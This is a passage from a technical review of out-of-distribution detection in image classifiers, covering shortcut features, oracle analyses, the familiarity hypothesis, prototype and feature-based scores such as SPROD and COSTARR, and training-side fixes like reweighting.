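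A network learns a shortcut because it helps predict the label, as the background does in Waterbirds, where it differs between the classes. By contrast, the look of an X-ray predicts nothing within the training set, so the network can discard it and may then accept a picture that isn't an X-ray. Yang and colleagues report that networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the FPR95 threshold.

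They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on single-domain datasets, including medical and satellite images. It accepted as familiar 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of images of new classes from the same domain. With nearest-neighbour distances in the pretrained features, without the second round of training, the rates were 0.9% and 79.7%. The pretrained features therefore detected almost all images from new domains but missed most images of new classes from the same domain. However, real training compresses less than the theorem assumes, and the earlier evidence on feature contamination shows that networks can learn background features unrelated to the label.

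### The oracle and the two kinds of error

Li and colleagues measured how much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images a network's penultimate-layer features capture. They trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both kinds of image and tested it on further examples. A real detector has no labelled unfamiliar images to learn from, so the oracle indicates what a detector might achieve if its designers knew in advance what to look for. The features came from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the standard 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

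On the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two kinds of image. Li and colleagues attribute the oracle's shortfall from an AUROC of 100% to *indistinguishable features*. They attribute another part of the error to *irrelevant features*, which affect the Mahalanobis distance without helping to separate the images. To measure this part, they computed principal components from the familiar and unfamiliar features together, then recalculated the distance using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever worked best. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the total error of the Mahalanobis distance is

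$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 70%, the distance with selected components 82%, and the oracle 90%. Of the ordinary distance's 30 points of error, 10 come from indistinguishable features (100 − 90), 12 from irrelevant features (82 − 70), and 8 from other causes (90 − 82). In the tests, selecting components raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, and for the vision transformers it raised AUROC nearly to the oracle's level.

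Only the first term fits the claim that the network never learned the difference. The second covers differences that the features contain but the score obscures. A detector can't easily correct this, because which components are useful depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. For one transformer, the 32 components that Li and colleagues computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

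### Whether the error is irreducible

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error "irreducible" and argue that no feature-based method can avoid it. The experiment does not support a claim that strong, because the oracle is linear. Suppose one feature averages −3 for one known class, 3 for another equally common one and 0 for an unfamiliar class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A linear score has an AUROC of only 50%, because the unfamiliar images lie between the known classes, but the feature's distance from zero has an AUROC of about 97%. With hundreds of features, a linear classifier has more ways to separate the classes, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

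The oracle also uses only the penultimate layer. Each layer computes its features from the previous one, so a difference that is missing from the penultimate layer may still be present in an earlier one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports strong detection from Mahalanobis distances computed on features at several scales. It also reports that detection got worse when training forced each class into a tighter cluster.

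The oracle can also use any difference between two collections, including camera quality or framing, so its success doesn't show that the network learned what makes the new class new. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), for example, a linear oracle separated scanned memos from other scanned documents perfectly, but a detector without labelled examples had an AUROC of only 32.6%. The memos were already familiar, because the network had trained on them and they were among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%.

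That mistake can't explain the result for dogs, since the ResNet-18 had not trained on them. But it shows that a test's design can cause a low AUROC, and that an oracle can separate classes that are equally familiar. The oracle's error is best treated as an estimate of what a linear classifier on one layer of one trained network will miss.

### Uncertainty about the label

Output-based scores have the same problem with overlapping features, because logits are weighted sums of the penultimate features. They also fail to separate uncertainty about the label from unfamiliarity. A photograph of a keyboard and a mouse has two correct ImageNet labels, so softmax divides the probability between them, even though the network was trained on both objects.

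Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with several valid labels. Output-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Splitting probability between labels explains this result for the maximum softmax probability, but not for the maximum logit or the energy score, which do not fall when a second label also has a high logit. Objects in crowded photographs may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would lower their logits.

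The opposite error occurs when a network is confident about a new class. Li and colleagues trained the small LeNet-5 network to distinguish cars from trucks. It confidently classified dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. The network had learned to compare cars with trucks, and dogs happened to fall on the truck side.

Networks trained on ImageNet made a similar error with the "striped" class in Textures. All the output-based scores performed about as well as chance, and ResNet-50 was highly confident about many of these pictures. ImageNet includes striped animals such as zebras and tigers, so stripes alone may produce a high logit in a network that relies on fine, local detail.

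Such errors were common across 14 networks and the three collections of unfamiliar images. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and more than 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy scores. With the maximum softmax probability, ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, and ConvNeXt V2-L, a more recent convolutional network, accepted 69.6%. Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, ensembles, an extra class and larger models, and concluded that none removes the underlying mismatch.

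### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors still beat chance in most tests, even though their networks never trained on the new classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the maximum logit works because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects new ones. A network trained on birds may have no feature for bicycle spokes, but a bicycle doesn't activate the features for beaks and feathers, so every logit is low.

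Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the penultimate features with a value above 1. Images from the known classes had about ten such features on average, and images from the other four classes had about six.

They then tested whether the missing features belonged to the objects. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object from PASCAL VOC, a collection that includes object outlines, and kept seven other kinds as unfamiliar. They blurred the object in each familiar image without changing the background. If feature $j$ has the value $z_{ij}$ in image $i$ and $\tilde z_{ij}$ after blurring, its average change over the $N_k$ images of class $k$ is

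$$OO(j,k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_{ij}-\tilde z_{ij})$$

A value above 0.02 marks a *presence feature*, which is more active when the object is visible. A value below −0.02 marks an *absence feature*, which becomes more active when the object disappears. Each feature contributes $w_{jk}z_{ij}$ to the logit, where $w_{jk}$ is its weight for class $k$. Dietterich and Guyer compared these contributions in 857 unfamiliar images with their averages in familiar images.

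In the image with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.23, and absence features with negative weights lowered it by 1.11. All other features that responded to blurring lowered it by 0.18. Across the 857 images, presence features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

Part of this result is arithmetic, since a logit can fall only if evidence for the class decreases or evidence against it increases. The new objects produced hardly any evidence against the known classes, which is the informative part of the result. Blurring leaves the object's outline in place, so the method can miss features that respond only to the outline.

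If the hypothesis is true, the maximum logit should outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because the maximum logit gives weight only to features that matter for each class. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 88.3% for the maximum logit and 59.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, and the maximum logit also did better on the other four tests. This is weak support, because irrelevant features would harm the Mahalanobis distance even if the hypothesis were false.

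The view also predicts that hiding a known object should make it look unfamiliar. Blurring the known objects in PASCAL did lower AUROC, from 67.1% to 54.0%. Another prediction is that training on more classes should give the network more specific features, whose absence is easier to detect. When Dietterich and Guyer added 80 classes to ten known ones from CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though they computed the score without the logits for the added classes.

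If the hypothesis is right, a detector will also miss a new object beside a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the maximum logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. Familiar surroundings can cause the same error, as with the bees on a feeder that networks classified as hummingbirds, since the logit does not show which part of the image raised it. Scoring objects separately would help less here, because a crop around a bee would still contain part of the feeder.

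Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure the new features as well. They used a B-cos network, whose calculation for any given image reduces to a single set of weights on the pixels. Their novelty score is

$$G(x) = 1-\cos\angle\big(\theta(x),x\big)$$

where $\theta(x)$ is that set of weights. The score is high when the weights match little of the image, which suggests that the network's calculation left much of it out. Adding this to a familiarity score reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. The overall gains were smaller. Across eight datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.3 points below to 2.9 points above that of FITYMI, a leading method that uses familiarity alone.

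### The invisible gorilla effect

Whether a detector identifies an input as unfamiliar can also depend on which features the classifier learned to use. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) names this effect after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

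Anthony and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested detectors on photographs with ink or charts. These photographs are shifted inputs, since the lesions still belong to known classes, but they wanted detectors to flag them because the diagnoses were less reliable. They report that the network's accuracy was 90.8% on familiar images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones.

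The lesions were reddish brown on average. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like the lesions the network had learned to examine. Across 40 detectors, those that use hidden layers had an average AUROC 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, while the difference was only 1.5 points for those that use the output or the penultimate layer.

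An experiment with chest X-rays gives better evidence that the training task matters. The networks learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Anthony and colleagues added small squares, each covering 1% of the image, and found that AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they darkened the hearts and trained new networks, AUROC instead fell by 4.28% as the squares went from dark to bright. This reversal shows that the first result did not arise simply because bright squares are easier to detect.

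Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour differences lie mostly in directions where the features of familiar images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to those directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on the skin images, a direction's variance had a rank correlation of 0.47 with how well it separated similar colours from dissimilar ones. The researchers used the charts to identify the five most colour-sensitive directions, and removing these before testing on ink reduced the gap for several detectors. If this explanation is right, the network did represent the ink's colour, but the score gave it too little weight.

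The results for red ink rest on few images. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 photographs with red ink alone, compared with 839 with black and 1,481 with purple. On the larger set of 947 photographs of small charts in similar colours, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 96.7%, only 1.3 points higher than for dissimilar colours. The researchers also chose the best layer separately for each kind of artefact, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

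The gorilla effect is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis. The hypothesis suggests that an object resembling a lesion should be harder to flag, but it concerns the maximum logit, and the gorilla effect was small for output-based scores. Both findings fit the idea that a detector responds to a new object only through features the network learned for other purposes.

### No score detects every kind of unfamiliar input

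A better network would not remove the need to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every detection score does no better than chance against some set of unfamiliar inputs, even if it uses perfect knowledge of the distribution of familiar images. The only condition is that different images can share the same score.

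The proof uses the fact that a score reduces an image to one number. Suppose the familiar source produces four images, A, B, C and D, each with a probability of one quarter. A and B both score 1, and C and D both score 2. A different source produces only A and C, each half the time. Images from either source score 1 half the time and 2 half the time, so no threshold can separate the sources and AUROC is 50%. A score that gave A and C higher values than B and D could separate these two sources, but it would fail against some other source.

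The theorem does not rule out separating boats from ducks. In its example, the unfamiliar source produces images that the familiar source also produces, whereas a collection of bird photographs should contain none that show only a boat. Zhang and colleagues note that a perfect model of the familiar source can completely separate two sources that never produce the same image. They attribute the failures of real generative models to errors in estimating the familiar source.

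*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no learning guarantee holds for all distributions, and identifies conditions under which detection can succeed. A claim that a detector works therefore needs to specify which unfamiliar inputs it covers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, the principal components that helped with one collection did harm with others.

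### Is a shortcut a separate cause?

A shortcut could be a special case of the failure that Li and colleagues describe. If water predicts the label, a network can lower its loss without learning much about birds, and it then lacks the features needed to tell a boat from a bird. Under the familiarity hypothesis, water is also another familiar feature. This view fits the poor detection of empty Waterbirds scenes even at $r=0.5$.

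The results on coloured digits suggest a separate cause. The networks had to distinguish zeros from ones at every correlation strength, but the energy score missed far more new digits as the correlation grew, while the Gram score still caught nearly all of them at the highest strength. The shortcut seems to have changed how the output used the features more than which features the network learned. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) likewise treats spurious correlations and close resemblance between new and known classes as distinct sources of error.

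Researchers could help settle the question by measuring an oracle's performance at different correlation strengths. Ming and colleagues varied the correlation but did not train an oracle, and Li and colleagues trained oracles without varying the correlation. To combine the two approaches, researchers would train networks on the same birds at several values of $r$, then test them on known birds and new objects placed on identical backgrounds, so that the oracle could not use the background to tell them apart.

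If the oracle's AUROC fell as the correlation grew, the shortcut would be keeping the network from learning about the objects, and this would be a special case of Li and colleagues' argument. If the oracle's AUROC stayed high while the detector's fell, the shortcut would be a separate cause of failure, because the features would still contain what sets the new classes apart. A poor oracle result at $r=0.5$ would point to a failure that the correlation could not explain.

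## The view that the features suffice and the scoring rule wastes them

A network's features can contain the information needed to tell a boat from a duck even if its output classifies both as waterbirds. A ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds has 512 penultimate features but only two logits. On the coloured digits, the Gram score detected nearly all the new digits in networks whose softmax output missed many. If this is typical, the features are good enough, and detection fails because the scoring rule discards most of the information in them.

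Softmax can give the same confidence to an image close to a known class and an image far from all of them. Suppose there are two known classes, and one image lies at distances of 0.5 and 3.5 from their centres, while another lies at distances of 6 and 9. If softmax turns the negative distances into probabilities, both images get a top probability of 95%, because the two distances differ by 3 in each case. A detector that uses the smallest distance can tell the images apart, because it scores one 0.5 and the other 6.

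### How SPROD builds its prototypes

Zohrabi and colleagues presented a detector based on such distances, called SPROD, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It uses a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change, and needs no labels for the spurious features. It represents each class by one or more *prototypes*, which are averages of feature vectors scaled to length one. The score is the negative distance to the nearest prototype $p$ of any class:

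$$S(x) = -\min_p \lVert u(x) - p \rVert$$

SPROD finds the prototypes in three stages. A simplified example has two features, one for the bird and one for the background, and leaves out the scaling. Of ten waterbirds, eight are on water at $(2, 3)$. The other two are on land, one at $(2, -3)$ and one with a more distinctive shape at $(3, -3)$. The ten landbirds have the same coordinates with both signs reversed.

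In its first stage, SPROD averages each class to get a prototype. The waterbird prototype is $(2.1, 1.8)$ and the landbird prototype is $(-2.1, -1.8)$. An empty lake at $(0, 3)$ is 2.4 from the nearest prototype, while the two waterbirds on land are 4.3 and 4.9 away. A detector that used only these prototypes would rank the empty lake as more familiar than either bird.

In the second stage, SPROD classifies the training images by their nearest prototype, then averages the correctly and wrongly classified images of each class separately. The waterbird at $(2, -3)$ is closer to the landbird prototype, so it forms a group of its own. The other nine waterbirds average $(2.1, 2.3)$. With more than two classes, SPROD makes a separate group for each wrong answer, on the assumption that the images in a group share a spurious feature with the class they resemble.

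One waterbird on land is still in the wrong group, because its distinctive shape was enough for the first prototype to classify it correctly. In the third stage, SPROD reassigns each image to the group in its class with the nearest average, then recomputes the averages. The bird at $(3, -3)$ is 5.4 from the larger group's average and 1 from the other, so it changes groups. The final waterbird prototypes are $(2, 3)$ and $(2.5, -3)$. Both birds on land are 0.5 from the nearest prototype and the empty lake is 2 away, so a threshold between those distances separates the birds from the lake.

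### Twelve detectors on the same features

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors, using features from a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were landscapes for Waterbirds, and scenes with an extra object but no car for UrbanCars. For CelebA, they were bald men, and the known classes were blond hair and other hair. Animals MetaCoCo, a new collection, has photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight kinds of setting, and each test held out two of the animals as unfamiliar. The fifth benchmark used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes. Its unfamiliar images came from Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs show a cue without the object it usually appears with. The table gives AUROC for six of the twelve detectors, with the average FPR95 in the last column.

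| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | ImageNet cues | Average | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62.3% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 61.9% | 88.4% |
| Maximum logit | 62.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% | 80.2% | 81.9% | 61.6% | 88.5% |
| Energy | 62.0% | 45.4% | 38.4% | 79.9% | 80.6% | 61.3% | 88.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2% | 57.8% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
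| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 61.6% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 49.1% |

On Waterbirds, the maximum softmax probability accepted 87.9% of the empty landscapes at the FPR95 threshold, while nearest neighbours accepted only 4.8%. On UrbanCars, the output-based scores did worse than guessing, so they tended to rank scenes without a car as more familiar than pictures of cars. They also failed on house numbers and two collections of ordinary scenes, which shared no cue with UrbanCars. The maximum softmax probability averaged an AUROC of 52.6% on these images, while nearest neighbours separated them from the cars perfectly, using information that was present in the features but lost in the output.

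However, detectors that use the features can still perform poorly. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts the distance to each class by the distance to the whole training set, had the lowest average AUROC of the twelve detectors, 58.2%. The choice of distance also mattered a great deal on Waterbirds with ResNet-18 features, where FPR95 was 69.1% with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 25.1% with nearest neighbours and 7.3% with SPROD.

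SPROD's use of misclassified images seems to explain only a small part of its success. When Zohrabi and colleagues instead found the same number of prototypes with k-means, a standard clustering method that ignores classification errors, average AUROC was 84.2%, compared with 85.0% for SPROD. The largest difference was on CelebA, where SPROD scored 4.3 points higher. On Waterbirds, using a single average per class was competitive with the full method at $r=0.5$, but the full method performed better at $r=0.9$.

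Zohrabi and colleagues provide the best evidence that a score can waste information. They kept the images, features and prototypes the same and changed only the last step, by applying softmax to the distances. Detection became much worse on the three datasets with two classes, but declined less with 24 or 100 classes. This fits how softmax works, since it keeps only one difference between distances when there are two classes but 99 when there are 100, which together give much more information about where the image lies.

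### What pretraining contributes

The ResNet-50 had learned its features from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include many kinds of bird, so it could recognise birds without having trained on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. This generally made detection worse in both networks, and it harmed feature-based detectors more than output-based ones.

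If the score were the only problem, detectors that use the features should have kept most of their advantage. Their larger loss suggests that training on Waterbirds removed or obscured useful information in the features. The claim that the features suffice therefore applies mainly to features from broad pretraining.

The UrbanCars scenes also have the same weakness as the empty Waterbirds landscapes, because the known object is missing. In both datasets, a detector could respond to the outline of the pasted object. The animals are a better test of whether features distinguish a new object from known ones, because new and known animals appear in similar settings. On the animals, nearest neighbours and the maximum softmax probability had the same AUROC, and SPROD's was only 2.4 points higher.

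CelebA is a harder case for this view. SPROD had the best AUROC of the twelve detectors, 61.6%, but its FPR95 was 93.7%, barely below the 95% expected from random scores. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the benchmark with nine other pretrained networks, including larger convolutional networks and transformers. SPROD's AUROC on CelebA ranged from 54.8% to 67.1% across the ten networks, and its FPR95 never fell below 91.8%.

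Bald men may look familiar because most of these networks had little reason to learn about hair, so a bald man and a man with short hair have similar features. In that case, no change to the score would help much. CelebA's well-known label errors are a less likely explanation. They could blur the difference between blond and other hair, but that alone should not make bald men look familiar, because SPROD uses the nearest prototype regardless of its class.

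Distances also lose much of their advantage when there are many classes. On the ImageNet cues, the maximum softmax probability did better than nearest neighbours and far better than the Mahalanobis distance. SPROD led the next best detector, which uses gradients, by 0.1 points. SPROD's second stage is less suited to this test because most of the cues belong to a single class. A bird feeder, for example, is a cue for hummingbirds, so it does not make them look like another class. On the animals, with features from ConvNeXt-B, the energy score did better than SPROD (93.6% against 92.0%).

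### When extra information raises the error

Features computed from the whole image contain the background as well as the object, and a distance counts both. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses how correlations between parts of an image can then make detection worse. Suppose the score adds up evidence from several parts, and the totals follow normal distributions with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ for familiar and unfamiliar images. If the threshold accepts a share $\lambda$ of the familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it accepts is

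$$\text{FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}} + \Phi^{-1}(\lambda)\,\sigma_{\text{in}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

When ducks and water usually occur together, the evidence for each tends to rise and fall together across images. This widens the spread of the familiar images' scores, so the threshold has to fall to keep accepting 95% of them. If a score is the sum of two independent parts, each with a variance of 1, and the mean totals for familiar and unfamiliar images differ by 3, FPR95 is 32%. If the parts have a covariance of 0.5 in the familiar images alone, FPR95 rises to 46%, although neither part has become less informative.

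### Small weights in the final layer

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of information to the weights of the final layer. Each class needs only some of the features, so training gives many of the others a weight near zero. According to their *attenuation hypothesis*, this helps separate the known classes but hides features that would reveal a new class.

Suppose the weights for "duck" are 1 for a beak and 0.01 for a wheel. A duck with feature values of $(8, 0)$ gets a logit of 8. An unfamiliar image with values of $(8, 10)$ gets 8.1, so the wheel barely changes the logit. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's features by the weights gives $(8, 0.1)$, which points in nearly the same direction as the duck's features. Without the weights, the two images' features point in clearly different directions, with a cosine of 0.62.

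This extends the familiarity hypothesis by suggesting why logits hardly respond to new features. COSTARR, the detector that Rabinowitz and colleagues propose, puts the unweighted and weighted features for the predicted class $m$ into one long vector, $v(x) = [h(x),\, h(x) \odot w_m]$, where $\odot$ multiplies the features and weights one by one. It compares this vector with $\mu_m$, the average over correctly classified training images of that class:

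$$S(x) = \tilde z_m(x) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \cos\angle\big(v(x), \mu_m\big)\Big)$$

Here $\tilde z_m$ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one ImageNet class, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared familiar images with the unfamiliar images that a network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 9.0 for the familiar images and 8.1 for the unfamiliar ones, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

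They then tested COSTARR on five networks and four collections of unfamiliar images. Their measure resembles AUROC, except that a familiar image counts as a success only if the detector accepts it and the network classifies it correctly. COSTARR beat the five other methods in all 20 combinations. To test the hypothesis, they removed parts of the score. The table shows the results for NINCO, a collection whose creators took care to exclude ImageNet's classes.

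| What the score uses | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt V2-H | Hiera-H (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | 36.5% | 77.2% | 80.7% |
| Unweighted features | 68.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Both kinds of features | 69.0% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Both, multiplied by the logit (COSTARR) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 81.2% |

If small weights hid much of the information about new classes, the unweighted features should detect those classes clearly better than the weighted ones. They did so only in ResNet-50. In the two newer networks, the difference was at most 0.2 points.

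Even the result for ResNet-50 is hard to interpret, because the versions without the logit also chose the class differently. They used the class whose average was most similar to the image, whereas COSTARR uses the one with the highest logit. The weighted features may have scored badly because of misclassified known images rather than a failure to detect unfamiliar ones. Using the same predicted class in every version would separate these two effects.

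### Changes in the training recipe

Most detectors are developed on networks trained in the standard way, so their scores may not suit other networks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods of altering the images, schedules or objectives. The unfamiliar images came from eight collections and ranged from objects similar to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

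Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.2%, then fell slightly (−0.08). The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. Some detectors worked well with some training recipes and badly with others, and this interaction between network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector explained alone.

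Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much each score confuses a classification error with an unfamiliar image. The table gives AUROC for three scores, averaged over the networks and kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Score | Correctly classified vs. unfamiliar | Misclassified vs. unfamiliar | Correctly classified vs. misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
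| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| Gram | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The maximum softmax probability was slightly better than the other two when the network had classified the familiar image correctly, but it also gave low scores to misclassified familiar images. The Gram score, which uses features from many layers, did not distinguish correct from incorrect classifications. This supports the claim that features contain information about unfamiliarity that the output mixes with uncertainty about the label. However, that mixing helps a user who wants to catch every wrong answer, whatever its cause.

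The Gram score was also stable across training recipes, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points below its result on the standard ResNet-50. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank but varied much more. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that such methods depend on activation patterns typical of standard training. Recipes that blend training images or paste them together, such as MixUp and CutMix, change those patterns by compressing the features and leaving more of them near zero. How much information a scoring rule wastes can therefore depend on how the network was trained, even when the architecture is the same.

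### New classes or a changed appearance

The digits and clothing, and the synthetic patterns, are two of the four kinds of unfamiliar image in that study. They look nothing like photographs, so a detector can flag them by appearance alone. To remove this cue, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the larger ImageNet, which its creators had assembled in the same way as the standard one. They excluded broader and narrower versions of the known classes, all living things, and classes that people could easily confuse with known ones, such as violas and violins.

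They tested the detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table compares average AUROC on their collection with that on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another source. In the last column, the familiar images are sketches of known classes instead of photographs.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
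| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

When the photographs came from the same source, nearest neighbours did only slightly better than guessing and 20 points worse than the maximum softmax probability. In the last column, nearest neighbours ranked a photograph of a new class as more familiar than a sketch of a known one about three times out of four. The output-based scores made this mistake less often. Distances in feature space were thus more sensitive to appearance and less sensitive to class than the output-based scores were.

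The maximum logit's advantage over the maximum softmax probability also shrank, from 3.3 points to 0.7. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new classes almost identically. The maximum logit did better because it gave higher scores to familiar images that the network had misclassified, the same confusion that Krumpl and colleagues measured.

Yang and colleagues also applied the detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The Mahalanobis distance still tended to flag blurred photographs as unfamiliar and to accept noisy ones, while its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50%. They argue that every image should be equally unfamiliar to an untrained network. However, the detector takes its averages from familiar images, so it can respond to a real difference in appearance even when the network has learned nothing about the classes.

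This sensitivity may also have helped COSTARR, since NINCO's images come from different sources than ImageNet's. COSTARR's unweighted features could have responded to how the photographs looked as well as what they showed.

Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 98.6% on the empty landscapes and 59.3% on ImageNet-OOD, although the features came from networks trained on ImageNet in both cases. The landscapes contain no bird, whereas ImageNet-OOD shows new objects in photographs that closely resemble the familiar ones. Output-based scores reached about 80% on the same networks, so a better score could close part of that gap. But even Li and colleagues' oracle could not clearly separate the harder collections from ImageNet.

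## Whether changes to training make detection better

Changing how a network is trained can show what it would have detected had it learned something else, whereas a new detection score can't, because it leaves the network unchanged. If shortcuts cause the failures, breaking the link between background and label should make a boat on a lake easier to flag. If the failures occur instead because training doesn't require a classifier to learn what distinguishes new classes, the same change should help little with new classes that resemble known ones. If the features are sufficient but the score uses them poorly, improving the features alone should still leave a gap between a detector and an oracle that uses the same features.

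### Reweighting the training images

Zhang and Ranganath tested the shortcut explanation with what they call nuisance-aware detection. They started from an idea in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which is to train as though the background and the label were independent. If $z$ is the background and $p_D$ the distribution of the training images, each image's loss gets the weight

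$$w(y,z) = \frac{p_D(y)}{p_D(y \mid z)}$$

In Waterbirds with $r=0.9$ and equally common classes, a waterbird on water gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and a waterbird on land gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Among 1,000 images, the majority group of 900 and the minority group of 100 then each have a total weight of 500. A classifier that ignores the bird and assigns 90% probability to the class that usually appears with the background has an average loss of 0.33 without the weights. With them, its loss is 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to each class. In the earlier two-input example, the weights also make the spurious feature's first gradient exactly zero, which removes its head start.

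The weights become very large when a group is small. In the original Waterbirds, the formula gives each of the 56 waterbirds on land a weight of nearly 15, so these photographs make up 17% of the weighted total. A network can also memorise them, and their weights then have little effect. Zhang and Ranganath reduced this risk by keeping the version of the network with the lowest reweighted loss on validation images.

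Reweighting improved output-based detection of spurious OOD inputs. On Waterbirds at $r=0.7$, the AUROC of the energy score rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, a gain of about twice its standard error with four runs of each method. Detection with the maximum softmax probability also improved on CelebA and the coloured digits, but the energy score did not improve on the digits. The digits are the most important test here because the unfamiliar images contained new digits instead of empty backgrounds.

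Detection improved with reweighting, but accuracy on the known birds did not. At $r=0.7$, accuracy averaged equally over the groups was 93.1% with standard training and 92.9% with reweighting. This fits the wrong-cue view, in which a background can harm detection more than accuracy on known classes. However, the weights for Waterbirds also made the two classes count equally, which standard training did not. A network trained mostly on landbirds is biased toward predicting "landbird", and removing that bias may explain part of the gain in detection.

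Reweighting requires a background label for each image, or a substitute for one. Zhang and Ranganath got similar results on Waterbirds using the outer border of the picture. They trained a second network to predict the class from the border alone and used its probabilities as $p_D(y \mid z)$. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proposes corrupting the image so that the object becomes unrecognisable but the spurious feature survives. Shuffling patches can do this for some cues, but if cows often appear with dogs, it destroys the dog as well as the cow. Both approaches require someone to know roughly what the spurious feature is.

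### Removing the background from the features

Reweighting changes how much the output depends on the background, but the features can still contain it. For feature-based detection, Zhang and Ranganath therefore added a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_w\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, I_w\big(z;\, h(x), y\big)$$

The subscript $w$ means that both terms use the reweighted data. The mutual information $I_w$ measures how much the features and the label together reveal about the background. A second network, the critic, estimates it by predicting the background from the features and the label. The classifier learns features that make this prediction harder.

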